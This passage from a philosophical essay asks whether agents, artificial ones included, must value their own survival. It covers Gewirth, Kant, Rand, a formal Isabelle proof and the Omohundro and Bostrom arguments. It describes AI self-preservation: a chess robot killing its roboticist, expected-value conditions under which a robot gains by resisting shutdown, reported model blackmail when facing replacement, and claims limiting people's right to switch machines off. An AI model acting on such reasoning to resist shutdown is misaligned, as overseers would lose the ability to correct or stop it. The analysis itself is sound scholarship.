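The plan in the last row does defeat itself, because it gives the agent a task to do after it has ceased to exist. An agent with an unfinished task therefore has a reason to postpone its end or to find someone else to do the task. The conflict comes from the unfinished task, so an agent without one would not face it.

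People often use something in order to give it up. The agent in the third row therefore need not be contradicting itself when it uses its agency to get rid of its agency, even though it rejects what it is relying on. Similarly, a monk who takes a vow of silence aloud needs his voice until he has finished saying the vow, but nothing he says commits him to wanting it afterwards.

### Choosing death

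People choose to die for different reasons, and some cases count more than others against the structural claim. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades acts for a purpose and knows that he will probably die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether this is suicide. Some say he intends only to absorb the blast and merely foresees his death, while others say he endorses dying in those circumstances. His action is coherent on either view, so it refutes the claim that survival must come first. It leaves open the weaker claim that every agent must give survival some value, because he may value his own life very highly and his comrades' lives more.

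People who kill themselves to escape suffering seem closer to giving survival no weight, though they too are often ambivalent. Many still fear death, and some choose methods that are far from certain to work. Those who act in confusion or despair are also poor counterexamples because the structural claim is about coherent agents. The Stoics offer a better one. Cicero reports their rule that a man should stay alive while most of his circumstances accord with nature, and may depart when most of them do not. A person could follow this rule calmly throughout life, including when choosing to die.

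People rarely if ever seek death for its own sake. They seek it as a means to something else, such as relieving pain, protecting someone, or avoiding execution. The encyclopedia finds no compelling example of a suicide with no further objective. For humans, then, death can be an instrumental goal just as survival can, and which of the two serves an agent depends on its other goals.

Kant nevertheless thought that suicide involved a contradiction. In the Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals (1785), he imagines a man who is sick of life after a series of misfortunes. The man's maxim, the rule he would be acting on, is to shorten his life out of self-love if living longer threatens more trouble than pleasure. Kant argues that this maxim could not be a universal law of nature, because the function of self-love is to make people further their lives, and a nature in which the same feeling led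 them to destroy their lives would contradict itself.

His next example is much more convincing. If everyone who needed money falsely promised to repay it, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money by making them. The maxim would destroy the practice it depends on. But if everyone whose future looked bad enough chose to die, the next person in that position could still do the same. The philosopher Harry Binswanger remarked in a 1977 letter, later published on the Ayn Rand Society's blog, Check Your Premises, that even a rule that everyone should commit suicide can be universalised without contradiction. Nobody would be left to follow the rule afterwards, but only because everyone had followed it.

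The contradiction therefore has to come from the premise about what self-love is for. Thomas Aquinas had similarly argued that suicide is contrary to natural self-love, whose purpose is to preserve us. It is hard to see why a feeling with that purpose could not have a different effect in extreme conditions. Self-love that kept people alive while life was bearable, and led them to end it when it was not, would be a consistent law of nature, and close to the Stoic rule. John Donne pointed out in the early seventeenth century that if the law of self-preservation ruled out suicide, it would also rule out every act of self-denial. In any case, Kant's maxim concerns a man who acts out of self-love, and the soldier with the grenade is not acting out of self-love.

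Kant's second argument relies on the authority of the will rather than the purpose of a feeling. He thinks a person's rational will is the source of moral duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore sees "a kind of practical contradiction" in supposing that this will is permitted to destroy the body that carries out its decisions. In The Metaphysics of Morals (1797), he adds that whoever destroys the subject of morality in his own person removes morality from the world as far as he can.

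This argument might show that suicide is wrong, but not that it is incoherent. A king who abdicates uses his royal authority to end that authority. He may be failing in his duty, but the abdication is valid, and nobody thinks he contradicted himself by signing it. The argument also requires a person to regard rational will as supremely valuable, which an agent does not do merely by acting. Kant himself was less sure about people who die for others. He left open whether the legendary Roman Curtius did wrong by riding into a chasm to save his city, and whether a man bitten by a mad dog did wrong by killing himself for fear of harming other people.

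Gewirth regarded suicide as permissible, which would be odd if his own argument had shown it to be self-contradictory. In Reason and Morality, he allows others to interfere with someone who intends to die, but only long enough to find out whether the choice is free, calm and informed. Beyleveld and the legal scholar Roger Brownsword hold in Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw (2001) that agents can waive the benefits of the rights Gewirth derives. Marta's right to life forbids her neighbour to kill her against her will, but it does not oblige her to stay alive for her own sake. She may owe it to her son to stay alive, but that would be a duty to someone else.

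A follower of Gewirth can still argue that an agent who chooses to die for a cause must value its life and freedom until it is ready to do so, because such a death usually takes some preparation.

Even this is too strong for some purposes. Suppose Joan wants only to be dead and doesn't mind how it happens. If a heart attack kills her before she can carry out her plan, she has lost nothing. Until she dies, she acts and knows she must be alive to act, but she doesn't value being alive, even for the next hour. Few people, if any, may ever have been like this, but the structural claim covers every possible agent. Joan seems to refute it, because her attitude contains no contradiction that Gewirth's method can be used to find.

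### An agent with nothing to lose

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand connected survival with goals in the opposite direction from Russell. His robot has a goal and for that reason has something to fear from the off switch. Rand held that an agent can have goals only because it has something to fear. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, reconstructs the argument, which in outline has four steps:

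1. A value is something that an agent acts to gain or keep.
2. An agent can act for a goal only if it stands to gain or lose by the outcome.
3. Living things can cease to exist unless they act to prevent it, and all their other gains and losses depend on that alternative.
4. A living thing's own life is therefore its ultimate value, by which it should judge all the others.

Rand supports the second step with a thought experiment about "an immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but cannot be damaged or changed. *Rand's immortal robot and values* (2010) quotes her conclusion that the robot "could have no interests and no goals", since nothing could be for it or against it.

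Robert Nozick answered her in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). According to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), he asked whether somebody could program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. If so, the machine would have values and the second step would be false. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) similarly argues that an indestructible robot with human abilities would still have values and the motivation to do great things. It could presumably want to prove a theorem or see a forest grow back, even though nothing could endanger it.

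Nozick also objected to the last step. Even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is a value, because a precondition of something valuable need not be valuable itself. Being cured of cancer is valuable and requires having cancer, but that doesn't make cancer good. The objection applies equally to any argument that an agent must value what it needs, including Gewirth's move from necessary condition to necessary good. The example differs somewhat from Gewirth's case, because the cure removes the cancer, whereas most purposes do not remove the agent. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that preconditions of valuable things are valuable, so defenders of these arguments need to explain why life is special.

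Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen argued in "Nozick on the Randian Argument" (1978) that life is not only a precondition of what living things do but also the purpose of it. A cat hunts and a tree grows towards the light in order to live, and on this view living has no further purpose. Cancer is a precondition of being cured of cancer, but it isn't the purpose of the cure. *In Defense of Natural End Ethics* (1983) defends their reading of Rand, and Rasmussen later described the approach as a life-based natural teleology (a theory of purposes in nature) in Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (2010). They have also developed their own ethics, which they insist in *More Different Than You Think* (2024) is further from Rand's than it looks.

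Irfan Khawaja, another interpreter of Rand, likewise thinks that Nozick's objection misses the point. In *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, he says people often misinterpret Rand's argument as resting on the fact that one can value things only while alive. He emphasizes instead that a living thing has requirements, and that it damages and eventually destroys itself if it neglects them.

This reply answers Nozick's example, but it turns the argument into one about biology. Moen objects that life may be the goal of an organism's activity without being what the organism ought to pursue, since the right thing to do isn't always what the body prompts. The reply also doesn't obviously apply to an agent that is not alive. Den Uyl and Rasmussen hold that a living thing pursues life as the kind of thing it is. For a human being, this includes living by reason, which might sometimes require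 giving up some years of life, as the Stoics thought.

Binswanger defended the robot example itself in his letter to Nozick. Suppose the indestructible robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it goes. Binswanger asks what makes the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect, if neither makes any difference to the robot. He can answer such questions about living things. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps keep the animal alive, so pumping is the heart's function.

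But an observer can also tell the piles from the footprints by interfering with them. The robot gathers the stones again if somebody scatters them, but it carries on as before if somebody rakes over its footprints. When a boulder blocks its usual path, it finds another way to the pile and leaves its footprints along the new route. An observer could learn the robot's goal from this without knowing whether anything could hurt it. Binswanger might say that this is not a goal in the full sense because the robot doesn't care about the stones. That may be so, but then his argument is about what it takes to care, and it wouldn't apply to an agent that pursues goals without caring in this sense.

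Even if only vulnerable agents could have values, their survival might not be their highest one. Check Your Premises, in a later discussion of Nozick, notes the philosopher Eric Mack's point that somebody could regard survival as a means to a life devoted to the glory of God or to the common good. Against this, Binswanger argues in his letter that life leaves no spare time, because whatever somebody does either helps to sustain life or uses up energy and resources that could have sustained it. This shows at most that devotion to God makes survival less likely. A devout person can accept that without inconsistency unless survival was already their ultimate value, which is what Binswanger needs to prove.

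The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, traces the problem to Rand's first premise, her assumption that things can only be good for somebody. Many of her opponents think that some things are simply good. Someone who agrees with them can die for a cause because the cause is good, without supposing that it is good for him.

Rand's followers disagree about whether someone who gives up life contradicts himself. Nathaniel Branden, for years her closest associate, claimed that anyone who acts without holding life as the standard commits a logical contradiction. Rasmussen explains the reasoning in a passage that Moen quotes. If nobody can value anything without valuing what makes valuing possible, and life makes it possible, then even a person who prefers not to live implicitly accepts the value of life. Preferring not to live would then be a performative contradiction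 of the kind Hintikka described, but Nozick denies the argument's first premise.

Moen grants the premise for the sake of argument and finds that the conclusion is still too weak for Branden. To avoid the contradiction, an agent need only value life to some extent. Moen's example is a hedonist, whose ultimate value is pleasure but who also values being alive, perhaps passionately, because the dead have no pleasures. He doesn't choose death by ranking pleasure above life, any more than Rand chooses pain by ranking life above pleasure. Moen's concession seems too generous, though. If acting shows that an agent values being alive, it shows this only about the time of the act, and someone who acts in order to die may not value being alive afterward.

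Binswanger disagrees with Branden, arguing that the choice to live comes before morality, so morality cannot require anyone to make it. Someone who does make it must then eat, work and think. In support he quotes Rand: "If he does not choose to live, nature will take its course." On this interpretation, Rand's ethics depends on the same condition as Gewirth's, which bases an agent's claims on its intention to continue as an agent. Both philosophers can criticise someone who wants to live and neglects what living requires, but neither has shown that everyone must want to live.

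### Agents that disappear

Some writers on internet forums about AI have tried to close this gap by arguing that existence comes before any other good. In *Contrary to List of Lethality's point 22, alignment's door number 2*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor False Name (2022) describes a zealot who believes that disembodied beings want all physical things to end, and who shares their wish. The zealot could consistently will this as a universal law, because the beings would survive to go on willing it. False Name therefore thinks that Kant's test needs a further axiom. False Name argues that anything good must exist to be good, and that a fallible agent can never be certain that a thing contains nothing good. The agent should therefore destroy nothing and always act so that further action remains possible, a policy that False Name calls "Going-on".

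The argument repeats the step that Nozick criticised. A good thing has to exist to be good, but it doesn't follow that existing things should continue to exist. The possibility that something contains some good doesn't show that it should continue to exist either, because it might also contain or cause harm. The policy also doesn't clearly favour the agent's own survival. If an agent discovered that it was about to destroy many other things, a rule against destruction could require it to stop itself.

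*Worldwork for Ethics*, a later version of the argument, adds that the zealot's scheme defeats itself because he must be alive to demonstrate that the spirits exist, and his death would undo the demonstration. But he needs to be alive only while he gives the demonstration. If he proved on Monday that the spirits existed and died on Tuesday, he could no longer repeat the proof, but it would be just as good.

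In *There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jamie Freestone agrees with Omohundro and Bostrom that a competent AI would protect itself, but thinks they have the order backwards when they treat survival as a means to other goals. He argues that self-perpetuation is the only thing that deserves to count as a goal, and that everything else an agent does either contributes to it or tends to vanish. On his view, an AI that wants to make paperclips has to put its own survival first because otherwise it won't last long enough to make any.

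His main example is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria give off light, which hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds them sugar in return. Each bacterium releases a signalling protein and glows only when the concentration of that protein around it is high enough. This normally means that it is inside a squid and not drifting alone in the sea, where glowing would be dangerous. The arrangement exists because bacteria and squid that had it left more descendants, and Freestone points out that neither the bacteria nor evolution planned it.

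This is a claim about selection. Agents that ignore survival tend to disappear, so most of the agents that remain will be ones that did something to preserve themselves. Freestone admits that it is tautological to say that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to vanish. The consequences can still be substantial. Suppose that a company runs a thousand software agents, of which half protect themselves and half don't. In any month, 1% of the first group and 10% of the second stop running, and nobody replaces them. The expected number of survivors after two years is

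500 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 393 that protect themselves,
500 × 0.90²⁴ ≈ 40 that don't.

About 91% of the remaining agents are now self-protective, although no agent has changed its goal or its mind. The 460 or so that disappeared from the second group need not have contradicted themselves. Some may have finished their work first, and those did as well as they could by their own standards. Self-protective agents are overrepresented among the survivors, so someone who looked only at them might wrongly conclude that reason requires every agent to care about its survival.

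The same reasoning can start from coherence. An agent whose aims conflict will waste effort and undo its own work, so it may well break down sooner than an agent whose aims fit together. Coherence would then be useful, perhaps even necessary, for lasting a long time. But it doesn't follow that a coherent agent must try to last, since the soldier's aims fit together and he died because he acted on them.

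Selection does not guarantee that the survivors value survival. A granite boulder lasts longer than any animal and values nothing, and a software agent may keep running for years because its owner makes careful backups. What selection favours also depends on what gets copied. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and a honeybee worker usually dies when she stings a mammal to defend the hive. Both behaviours evolved because they help pass on genes, and Freestone himself notes that the genes are what persist in the long run.

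The numbers for the software agents likewise depend on nobody replacing the ones that stop. If the company replaced each lost agent with another of the same type, the two groups would stay equal. If it preferred to copy agents that had let their operators switch them off, the self-protective ones would become rare. One of Freestone's commenters makes the related point that an AI would perpetuate itself chiefly by satisfying its developers, and might end up with that goal instead of survival.

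## A machine-checked version of Gewirth's proof and its use for artificial agents

Joan and the soldier are informal counterexamples to an informal argument, and Gewirth's defenders could dispute the details of both. Kornai proposed settling such disputes by writing Gewirth's argument in a formal language and having a computer check every step. He thought that if the argument passed, it would bind any artificial agent able to follow it, and so protect people from machines more intelligent than they are.

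### Kornai's proposal

Kornai wanted an ethical principle that people could rely on as they rely on a mathematical proof that something can't be done. For example, no AI can square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is and whatever it wants, and people can be sure of this without knowing anything else about the AI. "Utility is entirely irrelevant," he writes, because the argument applies to an agent whatever its utility function (a numerical measure of what it prefers), and even if it has none.

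He preferred a proof to a better off switch because of a rough calculation. Mass extinctions happen about once every 10⁸ years, and physics limits a processor to about 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year. For an AI to be no more dangerous than nature, it may therefore make a catastrophic error at most once in

10⁸ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁶⁴ operations.

Physicists know even their best-measured constants to only about twelve digits, so Kornai concludes that no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. The calculation is very loose, since it treats every operation as a chance to destroy humanity. A proof doesn't avoid the problem either, because the AI that follows it still runs on physical hardware.

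Kornai also sees freedom and well-being as a subset of Omohundro's drives and of Bostrom's instrumental goals. But he thinks Gewirth argues for a stronger claim, because Gewirth makes freedom and well-being generically necessary conditions of action, while Omohundro and Bostrom rely on what Kornai calls considerations of fitness. This is an odd description of their arguments, which start from what an agent's goals require. The claim that something is necessary for action is stronger than the claim that it usually helps, but if Regan is right, it gives no stronger reason to expect a machine to protect itself.

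### What the computer checked

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller, then both at the Freie Universität Berlin, took up Kornai's challenge in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), using a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL. The user gives the program definitions, premises and intermediate steps, and it accepts a step only if it can derive that step from what came before. It therefore stops at gaps that a human reader might miss, but it does not check whether the premises are true. A companion program, Nitpick, searches for a small imaginary situation in which all the premises are true. If it finds one, the premises don't contradict each other.

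Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first needed a logic that could express obligations. They chose one by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which the basic form is

O(φ | σ): φ ought to be the case, given σ.

The condition matters because people sometimes break rules. For example, Marta ought not to take her neighbour's sewing machine without asking, but given that she has taken it, she ought to return it. Simpler logics of obligation produce paradoxes in such cases.

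They also needed a way to handle the word "I", since Gewirth's argument is made from an agent's own standpoint. They used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words whose reference depends on who is speaking, and where and when. Kaplan counts "I am here now" as valid because it is true in every context of use, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat Gewirth's dialectical necessity in the same way, as truth from every standpoint.

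The argument did not go through as Gewirth left it. The finished version has nine premises in addition to the rules of the logic:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| If an agent acts for a purpose, that purpose is good for the agent | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for an agent, having whatever the agent needs for it is also good for the agent | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
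| Anyone could have freedom and well-being | Added to fit the logic |
| Anyone could lack freedom and well-being | Added to fit the logic |
| An agent from one standpoint is an agent from every standpoint | Added |
| Anything possible ought to be the case, given that it is good for someone from every standpoint | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, close to a passage in Gewirth |
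| Somebody interferes with something exactly when it is not actually possible | Added |

Nitpick found that these premises are consistent. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller set out to show that a computer can represent and reason with an ethical theory this complex, and they did. They write that they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory or compare it with others.

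### What the premises assume

The case for self-preservation depends on the second and third premises. Together with the first, they imply that any agent with a purpose must count its own freedom and well-being as good. The computer confirms that this follows, which nobody had seriously doubted. Regan argues that the second premise is false, and Nozick's example of being cured of cancer also counts against it. The third premise, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller word it, concerns what an agent needs in order to *reach* a purpose. If well-being includes staying alive, this premise is false of Marta's purpose, because her mother can finish the costume after Marta's death.

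The formal version also doesn't address some questions that mattered in the informal debate. It treats freedom and well-being as a single property, so nothing in it is specifically about life. Kaplan's contexts include a time, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller leave it out for simplicity. The proof therefore can't distinguish being alive while acting from staying alive afterwards, and whether an agent may coherently bring about its own end depends on that distinction. The proof also doesn't show that Joan contradicts herself. Being dead is good for her because it is her purpose, and the premises add that her freedom and well-being are good for her as well, but no premise rules out both being good.

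Some of the added premises are debatable. For example, the premise about interference implies that if Marta's illness makes her well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with it, even if the only cause is a virus. The symbol O also doesn't specify who has the obligation, so the proof uses the same operator for "I ought to secure my well-being" and "other people ought to leave my well-being alone". MacIntyre and Williams denied that the second follows from the first. The formal proof derives the second from the first without a premise about why Marta's needs should oblige her neighbour.

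The premise about what is good from every standpoint has a more serious defect, which anyone can check by hand:

1. Take any possible state of affairs φ and any individual a. According to the premise, φ ought to be the case, given that φ is good for a from every standpoint.
2. In Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing can be obligatory given an impossible condition. So there is a possible world in which φ is good for a from every standpoint.
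3. What holds from every standpoint does not vary from one possible world to another. So φ is good for a from every standpoint.

Everything possible is therefore good for everyone. Since Marta could lack freedom and well-being, lacking them is good for her, and the later steps of the proof give her a right to lack them as well as a right to have them. The consistency check doesn't detect this because the logic allows obligations to conflict. The published proof relies on this premise, rather than on the agent's action, to establish that the agent has a good purpose, so the conclusion would also hold for an individual that never acted.

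A small repair seems to be enough, which is to restrict the premise to things that really are good for someone from every standpoint. By another of the added premises, an agent is an agent from every standpoint, so from every standpoint it has some purpose that is good for it and that requires freedom and well-being. Freedom and well-being are then good for it from every standpoint too, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. The conclusion would now depend on the agent's having purposes, as Gewirth intended. But this case shows that a computer can verify a proof, and confirm that its premises are consistent, even when one of them has a meaning its authors can't have intended.

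### A claim that protects others as well

On the argument from usefulness, Russell's robot has a reason to keep Marta away from its off switch. That reason doesn't require it to spare her, and killing her might be the surest way to protect the switch. But if the repaired premises of Gewirth's argument were all true, the robot couldn't claim a right to its own well-being without accepting that Marta has the same right.

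In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2026), a later release of their work, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller separate two versions of the conclusion. In the weak version, every agent must accept "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". A robot could accept this without caring about Marta's rights. In the strong version, every agent must accept "Every agent has a right to its freedom and well-being". Isabelle verifies both. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add an example with two agents, who could be Marta and the robot. If each regards itself as an agent, the robot must accept that Marta has the right and that nobody ought to interfere with her freedom and well-being.

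The same reasoning applies to Marta. If the robot is an agent, she must respect its freedom and well-being, and switching it off would seem to interfere with both. In *Safety without alignment*, a follow-up to Kornai's proposal, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) largely accept this. They reject what they call the "AI-as-slave paradigm", in which people try to give machines human values and keep the machines subordinate, and hold that people must treat intelligent machines as having dignity. They also think their approach is safer in the long run, because values that people impose on an AI may fade as it develops. They expect its rationality, by contrast, to increase, since more rational AIs would have an advantage over less rational ones.

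Gewirth's argument can still permit switching a machine off. On his ranking of rights, Marta's life would come before the robot's uninterrupted running. An agent can also waive the benefit of its rights, so a robot that had delivered the coffee and had nothing else to do could let Marta turn it off without contradicting itself.

What counts as harm may be different for machines, too. Kornai and colleagues point out that rules against killing developed among beings who can't be copied or restarted, and that such rules may not be central for beings who can. If Marta switches the robot off overnight and restarts it in the morning with its memory intact, that is closer to putting it to sleep than to killing it. Gewirth's argument gives her a reason to keep a backup, but showing that the robot has a right to run without interruption would take a separate argument.

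### Whether a contradiction moves an agent

Kornai's comparison with squaring the circle is misleading in one respect, because no AI can square the circle but one that tries to lock Marta in her cellar may well succeed. A sound version of Gewirth's proof would show only that the AI had contradicted itself by doing so. Kornai knows this, and he discusses three ways an AI might accept the proof, or be able to understand it, and still harm people.

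The AI might not recognise people as agents. Human beings have often denied the rights of their enemies by declaring them subhuman, and Kornai asks what would stop an AI from declaring humanity "sub-PPA", meaning below the level of prospective purposive agents. The formal version rules this out by assuming that an agent from one standpoint is an agent from every standpoint, but a real machine has to infer from its observations which things are agents. Kornai suggests designing AIs with a deeply built-in ability to recognise agents, or proving that they ought to give the benefit of the doubt to anything that looks and acts like an agent, though he was not sure how such a proof would go.

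Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, had already argued that I must treat anything that behaves like an agent, which they call an ostensible agent, as if it were certainly one. Nobody can observe another being's mind directly, so I can't be certain that my neighbour is an agent and not a mindless automaton. But treating an agent as an automaton is the worse mistake, because it denies the agent the rights that every agent has, while treating an automaton as an agent only restricts my own conduct a little for nothing. An AI that accepted Gewirth's principle would have to reason about people in the same way. This helps with an AI that is unsure whether people are agents, but not with one that fails to notice that they behave like agents.

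Self-deception is harder to guard against. Kornai says people confront or suppress the thought "I know I shouldn't, but" at every slice of cheesecake. He expects AIs to have conflicting drives too, and imagines a system that runs a process but omits it from its own list of active processes. The part of such a system that reasons about ethics might sincerely accept Gewirth's principle while another part broke it.

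Finally, the AI might refuse to be rational. Kornai takes this worry from Nozick, who observed that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational, which somebody willing to be called irrational can ignore. In response, Kornai hopes for a theorem that no system of deduction can prove more than another unless it also proves Gewirth's argument. He calls it a "son of Lindström" theorem, after the logician Per Lindström, who proved a result about the limits of logical systems. AIs that respected Gewirth's principle would then have an advantage over the others and could restrain them.

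Kornai needs Gewirth's conclusion to follow from the rules of deduction alone. Nobody has proved that it does, and the existing formalisation makes it look less likely, because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller needed nine further premises. An AI could reject any of the nine without losing any of its ability to do mathematics. Even if the conclusion did follow from deduction alone, an AI could prove Gewirth's principle and then disobey it, just as a crooked lawyer can know exactly what the law requires and use that knowledge to break it.

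Kornai and colleagues recognise that proving something has to be connected to acting on it. They propose combining a theorem prover, which handles ethical reasoning, with a system such as a language model, which is trained by gradual optimisation. They leave open which of the two should override the other. In people, instinct sometimes overrides principle, which is why nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, and principle sometimes overrides instinct, as when somebody volunteers for a dangerous mission. They want to test different designs in a closed environment where the AIs can do nothing except prove theorems. The safety of the whole system would depend on how engineers connect its parts, which Gewirth's proof does not settle. Much of this work, they say, is still a research plan.

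### Why be an agent?

Even a machine that always followed arguments might be able to avoid Gewirth's conclusion. His method shows what someone must accept or else deny being an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, the philosopher David Enoch (2006) imagines a "shmagent" that doesn't mind denying it. The shmagent is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature philosophers consider essential to agency. If told that it can't count as an agent unless it values its freedom and well-being, it can reply that it never wanted to count as one.

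Enoch aimed the objection at constitutivism, the view that the norms governing action come from the nature of action. His point is often explained with chess, whose rules specify how the bishop moves but give no reason to play chess instead of a similar game with slightly different rules. If agency is like chess in this way, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason must come from something other than agency.

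One constitutivist reply, from Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), is that the nature of agency can give agents genuine reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. Similarly, somebody with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin, whether or not there is any reason to be a creature that feels pain. If Marta is an agent, then, Gewirth's argument could apply to her even if it gives her no reason to be one.

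Other constitutivists say that agency is inescapable, so the shmagent's question never arises. That is more plausible for people than for machines. Marta can't stop being an agent by announcing that she isn't one, and she would be acting if she tried. But engineers might choose to build a machine that fetches coffee reliably without acting voluntarily in Gewirth's sense. Kornai calls such a machine an instrument, accepts that the argument doesn't apply to it, and holds its creator responsible for what it does. Paakkunainen's reply doesn't apply to it either. An instrument could still be dangerous, because if it planned well enough, it might protect its off switch in order to deliver the coffee.

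### Precaution about machines that behave like agents

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether current language models are agents or instruments in Gewirth's sense. Some models have resorted to blackmail or deception in simulated companies when they faced replacement, which at least looks like purposive behaviour. The precautionary argument that an AI should respect people can therefore also be used to argue that people should be careful with AI.

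Beyleveld and Pattinson originally applied their argument to young children, fetuses and animals, among others. They hold that when a being shows only some signs of agency, people owe it protection in proportion to the probability that it is an agent. When people can't protect two beings at once, they should protect the one more likely to be an agent, other things being equal. On this view, a company should not delete a language model for no reason, but it need not regard the model as its employees' equal. If keeping the model running endangers people, they come first, both because they are more likely to be agents and because their lives are at stake. The company may then contain the model or shut it down if no milder measure would be enough.

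This gives human safety priority without anyone first having to decide whether the model is conscious. But that priority depends partly on doubt about the model's agency, and the doubt may not last. Beyleveld and Pattinson require people to treat any being that fully behaves like an agent as certainly an agent, with no exception for machines that learned the behaviour by imitating human writing. Once a machine met that standard, people could no longer claim priority on the ground that they were more likely to be agents. They would have to compare the harms, and a person's death would usually still count for more than the shutdown of a machine that could be restarted the next day.

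## The argument from usefulness: surviving in order to reach a goal

A machine that is only an instrument falls outside Gewirth's argument, but it might still guard its off switch if it plans well enough. Omohundro and Bostrom address this possibility by asking what an agent that is good at choosing means would do. The answer depends on how much being switched off would hinder its goal. Neither of them holds that an agent must value its survival to be consistent.

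### The chess robot

In 2008, Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He used a chess robot as his example because few goals look more harmless than playing chess. He first argued that a capable AI will come to behave as if it were maximising a utility function, and then worked out what such a machine would do about its off switch.

The first part of the argument comes from economics. In his talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive round in circles for ever, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards, and anyone who noticed could make money out of them. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that can't be exploited like this must behave as if it gave every outcome a value and every event a probability,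 and chose the action with the highest expected value. Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro thinks that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would go further and remove every weakness it could find, as long as doing so didn't take too many resources.

The second part is clearest in a later version, by Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot's utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. He then reasons as follows:

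1. If somebody unplugs the robot, it will win no more games.
2. A future in which somebody has unplugged it therefore has very low utility.
3. The robot chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, so it adopts the subgoal of preventing people from unplugging it.
4. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it adopts the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently.

Omohundro concludes that the robot will become a killer, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. But murder could interfere with its chess, since the police might destroy it and good players might refuse to play against it. The robot would have to compare killing the roboticist with hiding, pleading or making itself too useful to unplug, and the four steps don't determine which would lead to the most chess.

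Omohundro says the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer might be able to prevent all this, but he suggests in the talk that it would be difficult. If a designer gave an AI a revulsion against changing its own code, the AI might simply build another system to run the changed code. His example is about self-improvement, but a rule against touching the off switch could fail in the same way, since the robot would still have a reason to get round it and might persuade somebody else to remove the switch. Omohundro therefore recommends changing what the robot wants, by giving it cooperative goals alongside chess, and he would back this up with laws and enforcement.

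### Bostrom's version

Bostrom argues for self-preservation in a single paragraph, with weaker premises. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make success more likely by acting later, provided it still exists. It therefore has an instrumental reason to try to survive.

This argument doesn't require the agent to have a utility function or be fully coherent. Bostrom doubts that agents have a strong general reason to remove all their inconsistencies. He discusses inconsistent beliefs, which a bookmaker could exploit by offering a series of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping its inconsistent beliefs. The same seems true of the traveller with circular preferences, who is safe when not driving.

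Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist by willpower. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so keeps nearly everyone out of trouble. On his account, an AI would likewise protect itself because doing so was useful. That behaviour could easily stop, just as most people would stop filing tax returns if nothing happened to those who didn't.

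Bostrom is also more cautious than Omohundro about what anyone can predict. If his thesis is right, an observer can expect a capable agent to pursue survival where survival is useful, but not to use any particular method, because a superintelligent agent might find one that no human would have thought of. Omohundro's prediction that the robot will kill the roboticist is therefore stronger than anything Bostrom's thesis supports.

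### When resisting a shutdown pays

The single-goal claim, that stopping an agent early lowers its chance of reaching a goal that needs it to keep running, does not yet tell anyone whether the agent should resist. For that, three quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the goal is reached if the agent keeps running;
- q, the chance that the goal is reached if somebody stops the agent;
- c, the cost of preventing the stop, measured as the chance of success that the agent gives up by doing so.

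The cost includes time and effort, and also any trouble that resistance causes, such as an owner who no longer trusts the robot with the kettle. If the agent prevents the stop, its chance of success is p − c. If it accepts the stop, its chance is q. It therefore gains by preventing the stop only if

p − q > c.

Suppose the coffee robot is on its way to the café when its owner reaches for the switch. If the robot keeps going, it has a 95% chance of delivering the coffee. If the owner switches it off, there is still a 30% chance that a colleague will bring some. Dodging the owner would lower the robot's chance of delivering the coffee by five percentage points, to 90%. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other two rows changes one circumstance.

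| Situation | p | q | c | Chance if the robot resists (p − c) | Chance if it accepts (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a colleague might bring coffee instead | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A better robot is standing by | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| The robot has a fault, which the owner will mend before restarting it | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

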